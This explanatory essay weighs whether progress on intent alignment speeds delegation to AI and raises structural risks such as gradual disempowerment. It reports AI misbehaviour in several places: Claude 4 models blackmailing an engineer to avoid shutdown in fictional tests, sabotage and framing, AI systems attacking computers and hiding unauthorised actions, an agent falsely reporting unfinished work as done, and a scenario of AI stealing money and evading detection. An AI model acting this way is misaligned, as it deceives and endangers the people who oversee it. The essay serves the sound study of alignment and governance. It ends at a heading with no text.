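# Does progress on intent alignment speed delegation to AI and raise structural risk?

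## Intent alignment, delegation and structural risk

An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal, the person or organisation it serves, wants. Much AI safety research aims at intent alignment because a very capable system pursuing goals that nobody chose could do enormous damage. The research also has commercial value, because people pay for systems that do what they ask and delegate more work to them.

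Some researchers think the commercial value of intent alignment is a safety problem. Andrew Critch, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), argued that giving everyone AI systems aligned with their users would not automatically make society healthier, and might hasten a destructive outcome. Each system could behave well while people gradually lost control of their common affairs. Some researchers respond that firms and governments will adopt AI whether or not it is trustworthy, with worse results if it is not. Others respond that people will keep their influence more easily if they have AI aligned with them.

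### What intent alignment covers

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the definition of alignment that Critch and others later adopted. Under this definition, an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is doing their best. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction or miss a bad side effect and still count as aligned, because the definition covers motives, not knowledge or ability.

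Suppose A buys apples for H because it believes H likes them, when H prefers oranges. Christiano calls this aligned behaviour because A was trying to get what H wants and had a false belief about what that was. An aligned A would also consider whether to ask H first, given how much the choice matters to H, how confident A is, and how annoying the question would be, though it might misjudge that too.

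Christiano conceded that the definition is "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine learning model. He thinks it is a mistake to equate a model's aim with the objective its developers trained it on, just as it would be wrong to conclude that humans have an incentive to maximise reproductive fitness because evolution optimised them for it. "What H wants" is even harder to define, and he considers working out its meaning part of the alignment problem.

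Critch separates intent alignment, where the system tries to do what its principal wants, from impact alignment, where it succeeds. The apple buyer has intent alignment without impact alignment. A system with quite different aims might also do just what its principal wants for as long as that happened to serve those aims, and so have only impact alignment.

Capability is what a system is able to do, and it varies independently of intent. Reliability, meaning how consistently a system does what someone asked, depends on both. An alignment failure can make an agent unreliable, as when it reports an unfinished job as finished because reports of success earned reward in training. So can a capability failure, such as misreading a smudged figure. The firm using the agent sees a wrong result in either case, since it can observe results but cannot inspect motives. Alignment research and ordinary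 capability research therefore both affect adoption largely through reliability, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which one led customers to adopt a system.

Intent alignment also doesn't ensure obedience to the law. Nothing in Christiano's definition restricts what H may want. If H wants to hide income from the tax office, an aligned A tries to hide it. Developers can add rules against such help, but those rules limit how fully A serves H. Strictly, an aligned system serves its operator rather than humanity, though an example Christiano gave in an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, can suggest otherwise. He illustrated misalignment with an AI that wants paperclips while humanity wants human flourishing. A system could also serve its owner perfectly and still not "fit into" society as Critch wants, by which he means that outsiders can see how it works and can tell that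 it is beneficial and fair.

### Delegation

Delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI system without a human fully checking each step. For example, an imaginary firm receives 5,000 invoices a month and uses an AI agent (a program that can operate other software as well as produce text) to process them. At first the agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order and prepares the payment, but a clerk still decides whether to approve it. After some months without errors, the manager lets the agent pay anything under £500 without approval, and the clerk checks a sample. A year later the agent pays all the invoices and has begun to choose between suppliers, while people check a smaller share of its work.

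Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, based their analysis on delegation because the meaning of "alignment" becomes unclear when several people want different things. They regard three human abilities as integral to delegating well. Comprehension is understanding how the system works and what it will do; instruction is being able to convey what it should do; control is being able to keep or regain command of the situation when the other two fail, for instance by shutting the system down. Intent alignment helps most directly with instruction. A firm can get better at instructing an AI agent while losing control. For example, if its staff no longer remember how the supplier accounts work, they can't switch the agent off without payments being missed.

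Critch and Krueger also distinguish cases by how many parties they involve. They say most safety research had concentrated on "single/single" delegation, from one human stakeholder to one AI system, where a well-organised institution can count as one stakeholder. They expect a working method for single/single delegation to lead soon to "multi/multi" delegation, with many stakeholders and many systems. They reason that outsiders will want a share in any powerful system, its creators may disagree about how to use it, the creators have reason to sell copies, and rivals have reason to build their own. In the invoice example, the suppliers acquire agents too, and the firm's agent then deals mostly with theirs.

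The combined effects of such a group are harder to predict from the behaviour of any one member. Critch and Krueger give the example of the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they trace to the trading algorithms of competing parties.

### Structural risk

Writers on AI risk have often divided it into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both categories tend to focus on the last step in a causal chain, the culprit or the malfunction. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which considers how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions and how that situation shapes the technology in turn. In this sense, structural risk arises from interactions among many actors and systems rather than from a single accident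 or malicious user.

Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which contributed to the war's outbreak and scale. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. If the interpretation is right, the railways contributed to the war even though they ran as their builders intended and nobody misused them.

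Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer a rough test for structural risk, which is to ask whether the danger would remain if one person had acted differently. A danger caused by a saboteur or a careless engineer might well disappear, but a structural risk would stay about the same because others face the same pressures. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope had become so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

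Real cases mix the categories. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in early 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cuts to the unit, and better vision software would have done little to relieve these pressures.

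Pollution is a plainer case, which Critch used in a podcast interview described in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020). A driver gets to work on time and everyone else breathes the exhaust. Economists call harm that falls on people other than those who make the decision an externality. The car already goes where its driver steers it, so more responsive steering wouldn't reduce the exhaust, and would increase it if it made driving more attractive. Still, people do sometimes control such problems. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, the agreement banning the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments signed it in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage.

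### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a detailed account of how well-behaved AI could create structural risk on the largest scale. They argue that economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests tolerably well, but that nothing guarantees this will continue. People steer these systems explicitly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit influence is the stronger of the two, though it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

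In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and payment for labour has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. Firms produce what people want because people have money to spend, and people have money mainly because firms need their work. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages dwindle, and without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, households lose influence over what the economy makes.

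States depend on people in a similar way. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has to keep enough of them on its side, and any of them can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live largely on oil revenue or other outside income. Because these states tax little, their citizens engage less in politics, and rulers can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. Culture has been protected because an ideology that ruined the communities holding it tended to vanish along with them, but AI systems able to create and spread ideas by themselves could keep it going.

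All of this can happen without any AI seeking power. Firms that insist on strict human oversight lose ground to firms that let AI decide on investments and supplies, and governments fear falling behind other governments. Remedies in one area can also weaken people's position in another. If the state distributes the wealth that AI generates, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but lose their say over where society is going, while in the severe one they struggle to obtain necessities in a nominally rich economy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this drift can occur even while each AI system successfully follows its local goals, and conclude that methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions are "not sufficient" to prevent it.

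This argument relies on incentives and historical analogies, and the analogies are only partial. An oil state still staffs its ministries and army with people, so it shows what happens when a state needs its citizens less, but there is no precedent for a state that hardly needs them at all.

Even if intent alignment is not sufficient to prevent disempowerment, it also doesn't follow that progress on it is harmful. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues describe people being displaced by more competitive machine alternatives, and competitiveness depends on price and skill as well as on whether AI does as it is told. Their argument becomes a worry about alignment research only if doubts about AI's obedience are now holding delegation back and better alignment would remove those doubts. Someone could accept everything in the paper and reject that added premise.

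### Harm per task and the amount of delegation

Progress on alignment can reduce the average harm per delegated task, and it can also increase the number of tasks people delegate. In the invoice example, suppose the firm's agent pays 1,000 invoices a month unchecked, and its mistakes cost £2 per invoice on average, or £2,000 in total. A better-aligned agent halves the average to £1. If the firm then delegates 1,500 invoices, its losses fall to £1,500, but if it delegates 3,000, they rise to £3,000. With *n* tasks and an average harm of *h*, the direct harm is *n* × *h*, so it rises only when *n* grows by a larger factor than *h* shrinks. Even then, the firm may benefit overall, because each extra invoice the agent handles saves some of the clerk's time.

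Structural harm does not fit into *h*. If a whole economy stops needing clerks, and then managers, the loss of influence is not an error in somebody's payments, and it could occur with every payment correct. The total therefore needs another term:

total harm = *n* × *h* + *S*(*n*)

Here *n* now stands for all the delegation in a society, *h* for the average direct harm per task, and *S* for the structural harm that comes with that much delegation. A single firm bears much of the harm from its own agent's mistakes but almost none of *S*, so *S* is an externality. How *S* varies with *n* is unknown. It might stay negligible until people have handed over most important decisions and then climb steeply. It might also depend less on *n* than on whom the AI serves. If loyal AI helps ordinary people defend their interests, better alignment could lower *S* at any given level of delegation.

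The dispute is over whether better alignment raises or lowers this sum, and by how much, compared with what would have happened otherwise. If firms would have delegated the same tasks to a worse agent, *n* stays the same and *h* falls, so the improvement is a gain. If they would have waited, *n* rises as *h* falls, and the net effect depends on the size of each change. Critch expects alignment progress mostly to make reliable AI arrive sooner, while Christiano expects it also to make AI more reliable once in use. Earlier arrival doesn't necessarily lead to more delegation in the end. If *n* would reach the same level either way, the structural harm from speed is that legislatures, courts and unions have less time to adapt, and how much that matters depends on whether they would have used the time.

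## The view that alignment progress speeds delegation

Andrew Critch, Wei Dai, David Krueger and Michael Nielsen have each argued that progress on alignment brings powerful AI into use sooner. They differ over why that is dangerous and what researchers should do about it.

### Less time for treaties

Critch reached his view in 2020 by asking who was likely to use each kind of AI research. He expected companies to use preference learning, which develops ways for a machine to infer what people want, mainly to model consumers just well enough to sell them products and get them to click on advertisements. That would help the companies release AI sooner, but he thought it would do little to help humanity survive. He thought much the same of alignment research in general, because it would make powerful systems usable earlier and leave governments less time to agree on treaties about their use.

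The argument has three premises. The first is that companies release a system once it is reliable enough. The second is that alignment research gets systems to that point sooner but doesn't get treaties signed any sooner. The third is that some dangers of widespread AI require treaties or laws even if every system serves its user well. If all three hold, alignment research leaves less time to prepare for those dangers and doesn't remove them.

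Christiano questioned the premise about release in a reply to Critch's essay. They were discussing research on robustness, which helps AI cope with conditions that differ from its training, but Critch's case against alignment research has the same form. Christiano suggested that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so the research would make the released product more reliable and perhaps slower. Critch answered that reliability matters so much in these decisions that he treats it as roughly the only factor. On that assumption, the research leads companies to release sooner but hardly changes the quality of what they release.

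Critch argued that people who care about human survival could do more good outside these two fields, because companies already have strong commercial reasons to work on them. He still recommended studying both for what they teach, and he said he wasn't asking anyone to fear robustness research for speeding things up.

Critch worries about the period after release, which he calls "the alignment revolution". As in his work with Krueger, he expects powerful AI that serves individual users to spread widely. He thinks society would then become too complicated for anyone to follow, and events would move too fast for humans to monitor. People would need algorithms to hold other algorithms to account, and he doubts that existing law could manage such an economy. He also opposes leaving the design of these arrangements to future AI, because people would then be less able to check whether its answers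 were reasonable.

Even tiny risks add up when people delegate to AI often enough. Critch imagines people delegating tasks a million times, giving up a little control each time. To be just 55% sure that none of these delegations ends in disaster, they would need to be about 99.99994% sure that each one won't.

He scored ten research areas on how much new work in them would help existential safety, which he defines as preventing AI risks at least as grave as human extinction. He called the scores entirely subjective and said he deferred to almost nobody in setting them.

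| Research area | What it studies | Critch's score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Inferring what people want | 1 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Coping with conditions unlike those in training | 1 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several systems that interact | 2 |
| Agent foundations | The theory of agents and their decisions | 3 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Avoiding unwanted effects while pursuing a task | 4 |
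| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 |
| Fairness in machine learning | Making a system's decisions fair | 6 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for making group decisions | 7 |
| Interpretability | Making a system's reasoning understandable to people | 8 |
| Accountability | Holding people and institutions responsible for what AI does | 8 |

Critch scored multi-agent research low because he expected companies to use it to run fleets of machines that interact quickly. Machines that cooperate better and faster than people might gradually disenfranchise people, and perhaps replace them entirely. This argument is the closest he came to what Kulveit and colleagues later called gradual disempowerment.

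Interpretability scored high because institutions that rely heavily on AI may become opaque to one another, which would make it harder for them to cooperate and for anyone to govern them. Critch explained the score for accountability by comparing technology companies with drug companies. To develop synthetic viruses, a drug company needed certification, standard safety protocols and outside audits, whereas a technology company could develop a dangerous AI system in private under its own rules.

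He advises researchers to prepare solutions that regulators could demand. Lawmakers find it hard to require something that looks technically impossible. Companies can dismiss a demand as unreasonable if the methods for meeting it are ten years of research away, but they'll struggle to do so if the methods already exist. So he wants computer scientists to anticipate what the public will ask of AI over the next 10 to 30 years and start publishing solutions early, without exaggerating how complete they are.

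Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, objected that Critch wrote as though demands for accountability were generally good. Established firms sometimes capture their regulators and get rules that keep competitors out, and people sometimes regulate activities they know little about. Filan still thought letting more people make demands of AI companies would probably help humanity survive, since nearly everyone wants to survive and outsiders may be less biased than a company about its technology.

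Christiano thought Critch had left out the most obvious benefit of alignment. If developers can control what their systems try to do, fewer systems will competently do things that nobody wants. Aligned AI might also help people negotiate and draft agreements. He suspected that they disagreed because they estimated the sizes of the various risks differently. Critch later said that the largest share of his probability of an existential disaster came from problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

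By 2024 Critch was making the point about speed more strongly. He wrote that advances in safety and alignment almost always bring advanced AI closer, because companies immediately use them in their products and their own programmers' tools. An obedient coding assistant will help build an unsafe system if its user asks it to. Interpretability, which he had scored at 8, can speed up development by showing developers what they are building.

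But he didn't treat speed as bad in itself. He was glad that OpenAI had released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public understand what AI could do. He also noted that computing power could accumulate during a long delay and make a later advance more abrupt. His support for early release complicates his argument about treaties, because an early release may also get governments to start work on them earlier. Since the safety of any technical field depends on who uses it, he asked researchers to work out who would apply their results and how.

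### Problems that leaders can see

In November 2025 Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI safety, gave an argument that depends on what company leaders and policymakers understand. He calls a safety problem legible if they can understand it and are therefore unlikely to allow a system's release while it looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to grasp or in a common blind spot, so they may well go ahead without a solution. He treats the difference as one of degree and uses two classes for simplicity. His reasoning runs as follows:

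1. Leaders hold back a powerful system until the legible problems appear solved.
2. Illegible problems don't hold it back, though some of them could be catastrophic.
3. Solving a legible problem therefore brings release forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones.
4. So work on highly legible problems does little to reduce existential risk and may increase it.

Suppose researchers will solve the legible problems in four years and the illegible ones in ten. Leaders release the system after four years, and people live with the illegible problems for six. If extra effort solves the legible problems in two years, people live with the illegible ones for eight. If the effort goes instead into making leaders understand the illegible problems, leaders delay release until year ten, or until an earlier date if the added attention produces solutions sooner.

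Dai concludes that making illegible problems legible is more valuable than trying to solve them directly, and is the most valuable work overall. Researchers are unlikely to solve an obscure problem and then get developers to adopt the solution when hardly anyone sees the need for it. He also warns that work on a problem can turn from helpful to harmful once leaders recognise that problem but still don't recognise others. He thinks researchers should then be ready to move on, even though their careers and institutions will tend to keep them working on the same problem.

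The idea came to Dai after he felt uneasy about the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joining Anthropic to work on alignment. He had long said he wanted more philosophers in the field, and he realised he wanted them to work on the problems others were missing. Many of the problems on his own list are philosophical, including how to make AI systems competent at philosophy. One reader suggested that gradual disempowerment is illegible too.

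Several readers doubted that leaders wait for solutions to any safety problem, legible or not. Another distrusted the form of the argument, in which people should forgo a clear improvement because others will respond badly to it. Dai replied that people who work on AI capabilities could defend themselves in the same way, since a more capable system is also useful in itself and does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it.

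Dai took more seriously a reply he associated with Christiano, that solving some less legible problems requires solving legible ones first. For example, researchers might need to practise on today's models before they can align systems too capable for people to supervise. Dai accepted that this could justify some work on legible problems, but asked whether other, less legible problems would still be safer and more valuable to work on.

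Another objection is that problems may stay illegible because they don't matter much. If people have thought about a problem for years and nobody can tell a clear story in which it leads to catastrophe, perhaps it won't. This objection has some force against the more esoteric items on Dai's list, but people can tell such a story about gradual disempowerment, and leaders could still fail to see it as a reason to delay a product. Dai sometimes doubts that anyone can explain all these problems to the people who matter. He has suggested the more modest aim of convincing decision-makers that there are probably important problems they don't understand, and that it is risky to decide based on the ones they do.

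*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives some reason to expect the gap between legible and illegible problems to widen. Chen and colleagues had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly because people might not notice an agent's mistakes on harder ones.

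A benchmark score makes a problem easier to explain and its solution easier to demonstrate, though it doesn't guarantee that a chief executive will care about the problem. If machines quickly solve the problems that can be measured, Dai's premises imply that companies will release AI systems earlier, while the problems that nobody can measure remain unsolved.

### The ditch of danger

Dai supposes that leaders will hold a dangerous system back, whereas David Krueger assumes only that they want to make money. In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger describes a "ditch of danger" on the way from poor alignment to good. Nobody has much incentive to deploy a badly aligned system. As alignment improves, the incentive becomes huge because the system can do many useful things, even though it does them imperfectly, nobody knows quite how it does them, and it isn't yet trustworthy.

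The incentive leads owners to take too much risk because existential risk is an externality. Krueger imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but have a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, but the owner personally takes only a one-in-a-million risk of dying in return for the money. Krueger says that if such systems exist, everyone will probably die quite soon. He would be right if enough people took the gamble. If a thousand companies each took it every day, the chance of extinction within a year would be about 31%.

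Caution also takes time. An organisation may spend weeks discussing its results and deciding what to do next, while an AI system left to itself could take the next step in milliseconds. Krueger dislikes the common term "alignment tax" for the burden of making AI safe, because it suggests that a developer can pay the tax and then have an aligned system. Much of the burden is finding out whether the system is safe at all.

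Krueger doesn't think good alignment would be enough either. He compares AI aligned with its users to everyone waking up tomorrow a thousand times smarter. Many people would probably start to exploit flaws in laws and norms that nobody had been clever enough to exploit before. If AI were aligned with its developer instead, it would be as if only the head of one AI company woke up a million times smarter, and that person would hold extreme power. Krueger allows that norms might adapt if the change came smoothly.

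He wants technical researchers to do much more to support governance and to learn from the AI ethics community, which he thinks safety researchers barely understand. He says society may need to forgo AI to a significant extent for a long time and should start preparing now. He points out that scientists have agreed about climate change for roughly 40 years but have not yet reached a consensus on AI safety.

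### How far alignment training generalised in 2026

How long AI stays in Krueger's ditch depends on how well good behaviour generalises from the situations a system was trained on to new ones. If it generalises easily, a trustworthy system may follow soon after a useful one. If it doesn't, developers may fix the faults that customers notice and leave others in place.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Most of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this training had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but didn't generalise to work as an agent with access to tools.

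Researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that resembled the tests and in which the AI behaved well. The average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and more such data reduced it to about 1%. Quite different examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, worked as well with one twenty-eighth as much data as that larger set.

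Training a model on close copies of a test could also make its test results misleading. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 in this way, and its blackmail rate was near zero, little different from that of Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't had that training. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5.

Training on broader material helped more. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and act) and stories about AI behaving well. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

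Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that the documents a model is trained on between general training and alignment training can change what it learns from the alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave. A developer therefore can't tell from the alignment training examples alone what a model will do in situations those examples don't cover.

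Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, gave a gloomier account in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also wrote that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they do write may catch fewer problems. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a separate report, from October 2026, on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use.

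These findings fit the middle of Krueger's ditch. Companies sell such systems widely, but Kutasov and colleagues say their audits can't yet rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) called most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. Nobody knows how wide the ditch is. The methods in *Teaching Claude Why* cut misbehaviour quickly, but the experiments mainly used small and mid-sized models, and the methods may work less well on more capable ones.

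Evidence that misalignment keeps AI systems from being used is harder to find in this record. Anthropic's assessments found the blackmail problem while Claude 4 was still in training, and the finding didn't prevent the models' release. A firm using Claude to process invoices would have been unlikely to encounter the problem. Commercial demand may therefore depend on how a system behaves in routine work, and improvements in that behavior can raise demand without making the system safer in extreme situations.

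### Safety that the market supplies

Krueger's ditch would matter less if alignment training generalised perfectly. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, makes a case that could still hold if it did. Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, is concerned with artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms people at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world. He thinks that many people have mistaken control over ASI for safety from it, and that the basic danger is the power it would give to whoever or whatever uses it. His argument can be put in five steps:

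1. A deep understanding of nature gives people the power to destroy as well as to build, and ASI will greatly deepen it.
2. There may be a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill most or all of humanity.
3. Safeguards on some systems won't keep such knowledge contained, because other people will build systems without them.
4. Alignment work makes ASI easier to develop commercially, so it arrives sooner.
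5. Companies will pay for alignment anyway, while the market provides too little of the work that would stop dangerous technologies from spreading.

He concludes that further alignment work mostly brings the danger closer, and that people who want to reduce it should usually do something else.

The second step adapts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis". Nobody knows of a recipe for ruin, but Nielsen offers candidates to make the idea plausible. One is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of normal molecules, which some scientists think would evade immune defences. Several scientists working towards them have publicly given up the research because of the danger. Another is an easily built nuclear weapon, which the American weapons designer Ted Taylor believed was possible. The bomb alone wouldn't end humanity, but thousands of people with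 one might set off a larger war.

For the third step, Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who found that retraining an openly available model to give far more help with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars. Nielsen also argues that finding out how the world works is a clear goal, whereas people disagree about what an AI system should refuse to do, and armies, open-source developers and companies will set different limits. He therefore expects unrestricted systems to be easier to build than aligned ones.

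People have usually dealt with new technology by letting it develop and fixing problems as they arise. Nielsen grants that this has worked for thousands of innovations and expects it to work for AI in the short term. But he fears that dangerous capabilities will build up unnoticed, faster than institutions can prepare for them.

In June 2025 he added a postscript of objections to the essay. One common complaint was that he seemed to want unaligned superintelligence. In reply, he compared alignment to arm strength for a swimmer who has weak arms and hopes to reach the Olympics. Stronger arms will help, but a swimmer who trains only to strengthen them will eventually swim worse. He sees alignment as a similarly subsidiary goal, and thinks that confusing it with the main goal of making superintelligence safe for humanity has already done damage. His main example is RLHF, the training method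 that helped turn ChatGPT into a popular product.

Another objection, from Steve Byrnes, a safety researcher and Nielsen's colleague at Astera, was that if the first superintelligence is going to take control of everything, then surely alignment is the goal. Nielsen replied that it would still be only one of the goals, and one that will always attract plenty of people. He suspects that alignment work has made such a takeover less likely but brought it closer in time, and he calls the issue "genuinely very complicated".

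Nielsen also considers the intuition that nothing cheap could cause immense destruction. His counterexample is fire, which one person can start for nothing. Fire cost the United States an estimated $328 billion in 2014, or 1.9% of GDP, of which $55 billion was losses and the rest was spent on protection. The example shows how much protection a cheap danger can require, but it also shows that a society can live with one. Nielsen also concedes that people in 5000 BCE might have expected disaster if they had known how much destructive power individuals would one day have, and that better institutions helped prevent it. But he thinks it would be foolish to count on governance improving fast enough again.

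When asked what to do instead, he says he wishes he knew. He judges work by whether it makes AI companies "more central and powerful" or builds governance and defences elsewhere in society. He favours work on governance, on a pause or slowdown, and on new institutions for controlling technology. He thinks one more person's effort is almost never best spent on alignment. He worries that even defensive work will increasingly rely on AI and so strengthen the companies. He believes many people doing alignment work at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

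Two parts of Nielsen's case are in tension. If companies will pay for alignment anyway, a researcher who refuses an alignment job may leave it to somebody else and delay ASI very little. Taking the job would then do little good or harm. That supports Nielsen's advice to work on something more neglected, but weakens his charge that individual alignment researchers have raised the risk. The charge applies better to people who make rare breakthroughs, or whose reputations attract money and talent to a company.

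### Where the four arguments differ

Gradual disempowerment is central only to Critch's argument, since he fears a society of obedient systems that people can no longer follow or govern. Krueger comes close when he imagines everyone becoming smarter at once, but the systems he describes are dangerous because they are untrustworthy. Nielsen's catastrophe could happen while people still ran everything. Dai's argument covers disempowerment only while leaders fail to see it as a reason to delay release, because once they did, solving it would become another step towards release.

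Dai's argument is also the only one that depends on leaders delaying release until safety problems are solved. If they would release a system regardless, solving a legible problem makes it safer without bringing the release forward. The other three arguments depend instead on customers wanting AI that does what they ask, and even an executive with no interest in safety would respond to that demand. All four, however, depend on poor alignment holding AI back to some extent.

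A breakthrough that made alignment training generalise well would remove most of the danger in Krueger's ditch, although he would still worry about laws and norms failing to keep up. Critch and Nielsen would expect the breakthrough to speed adoption and so bring the dangers they describe closer. For Dai, its value would depend on whether it also solved problems that leaders hadn't noticed.

Their advice to alignment researchers also differs in strength. Critch encourages people to learn from the field and then apply what they learn to governance. Krueger welcomes the growth of technical safety work and wants more of it to support regulation. Dai thinks it makes sense to discourage people from doing alignment work at AI companies, with exceptions for those who can explain why their problem is illegible or who help colleagues see problems they have missed. Nielsen advises people to avoid, as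 far as they can, "doing what the market wants".

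## The view that unreliable AI would be deployed anyway

If people would use AI just as widely without better alignment, alignment research mainly makes the AI they use less harmful and doesn't hasten the dangers that Critch, Dai, Krueger and Nielsen describe.

Christiano has supplied much of the case for this view, though not as a single argument. He argues that competition leads firms and states to use AI they know to be faulty, and that faulty AI, once widespread, leaves people with less influence than reliable AI would. He also thinks that leaving AI faulty to slow its spread is a bad way to gain time, though someone could accept this and still believe that faults slow deployment.

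### Competition

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, sent military leaders an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). He told them that moving too slowly was more dangerous than using imperfectly aligned AI. The strategy calls for the forces to get the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and for a new board to meet monthly to waive any obstructive requirement that isn't in statute. One project is to develop AI agents for decisions ranging from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps that end in a strike. Hegseth also said that the department now treats barriers in testing and evaluation as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

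Christiano gave a general reason for such decisions in his AXRP interview, when Filan asked why people couldn't take work back from AI. If AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, people who worry about its effects have nothing comparable to use instead. They could stop only by agreeing to stop together. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Christiano imagines a country that still understands its automated economy well enough to shut it down. But if it did so and China did not, it would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems can produce good forecasts of that outcome.

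Hegseth's strategy is also evidence that some faults deter buyers. He wants models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and he ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts within 180 days. Some of those limits come from vendors' terms rather than the models' behaviour. Still, the department doesn't want to buy AI that won't do what it asks, even though it accepts imperfect alignment in general.

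In the Cold Takes post *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, imagines commercial buyers behaving in much the same way. Early customer-service systems give false information or insult people, and companies train those faults away because they can't sell the product otherwise. Some observers conclude that the market ensures safety. Later systems steal money or fake research data, and companies train against each failure they discover. Incidents become rarer, partly because the systems have learned not to get caught. When an employee at one company warns of disaster, a colleague replies that the disaster he wants to prevent is a competitor getting to market first. In this scenario, companies have to fix the faults that customers notice, but competition still spreads AI with hidden faults.

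### The halt assumption

Dai argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that solving the problems leaders recognise brings release forward. A reader soon objected that this relies on "the halt assumption", that decision-makers will want to halt AI development if alignment problems clearly remain unsolved. The reader saw many unsolved problems but nobody halting development. For example, about a week after the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with its developer, xAI.

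Other readers explained why unreliable AI might be deployed anyway. One explanation was that companies that run software on their own servers tend to release it early, because users will find the bugs and an update can fix them. One reader expected competitive pressure to make developers release AI even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. Another thought that leaders already understand the alignment problem but ignore it because not building AI is too expensive, so they would suddenly take an interest if a solution became cheap.

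The most specific reply was about Joe Carlsmith, whose move to Anthropic had prompted Dai's post. The reader who wrote it believed Carlsmith's job there was to work on the model spec, the document that describes how a model should behave, and thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to delay a system because its spec was poor. The reader concluded that without Carlsmith, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon, but with a worse spec and a higher risk of AI takeover.

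Dai answered the general objection by changing his premise. He said the argument works equally well for safety problems "that are actually likely to gate deployment". A problem gates deployment if decision-makers insist on seeing it solved before they release or use a system. He suggested, for example, that xAI probably wouldn't release a model it considered too "woke", and that most companies wouldn't release one that announced a wish to exterminate humanity or helped terrorists make biological weapons.

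The reply preserves the argument but narrows it. If a poor spec wouldn't delay a release, the argument gives Dai no reason to object to Carlsmith improving the spec. The reply also weakens Dai's main recommendation, to make obscure problems legible. If leaders can understand a problem and still release the system, explaining it to them achieves little unless a law or a customer's refusal gives them a reason to stop.

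### Using AI without trusting it

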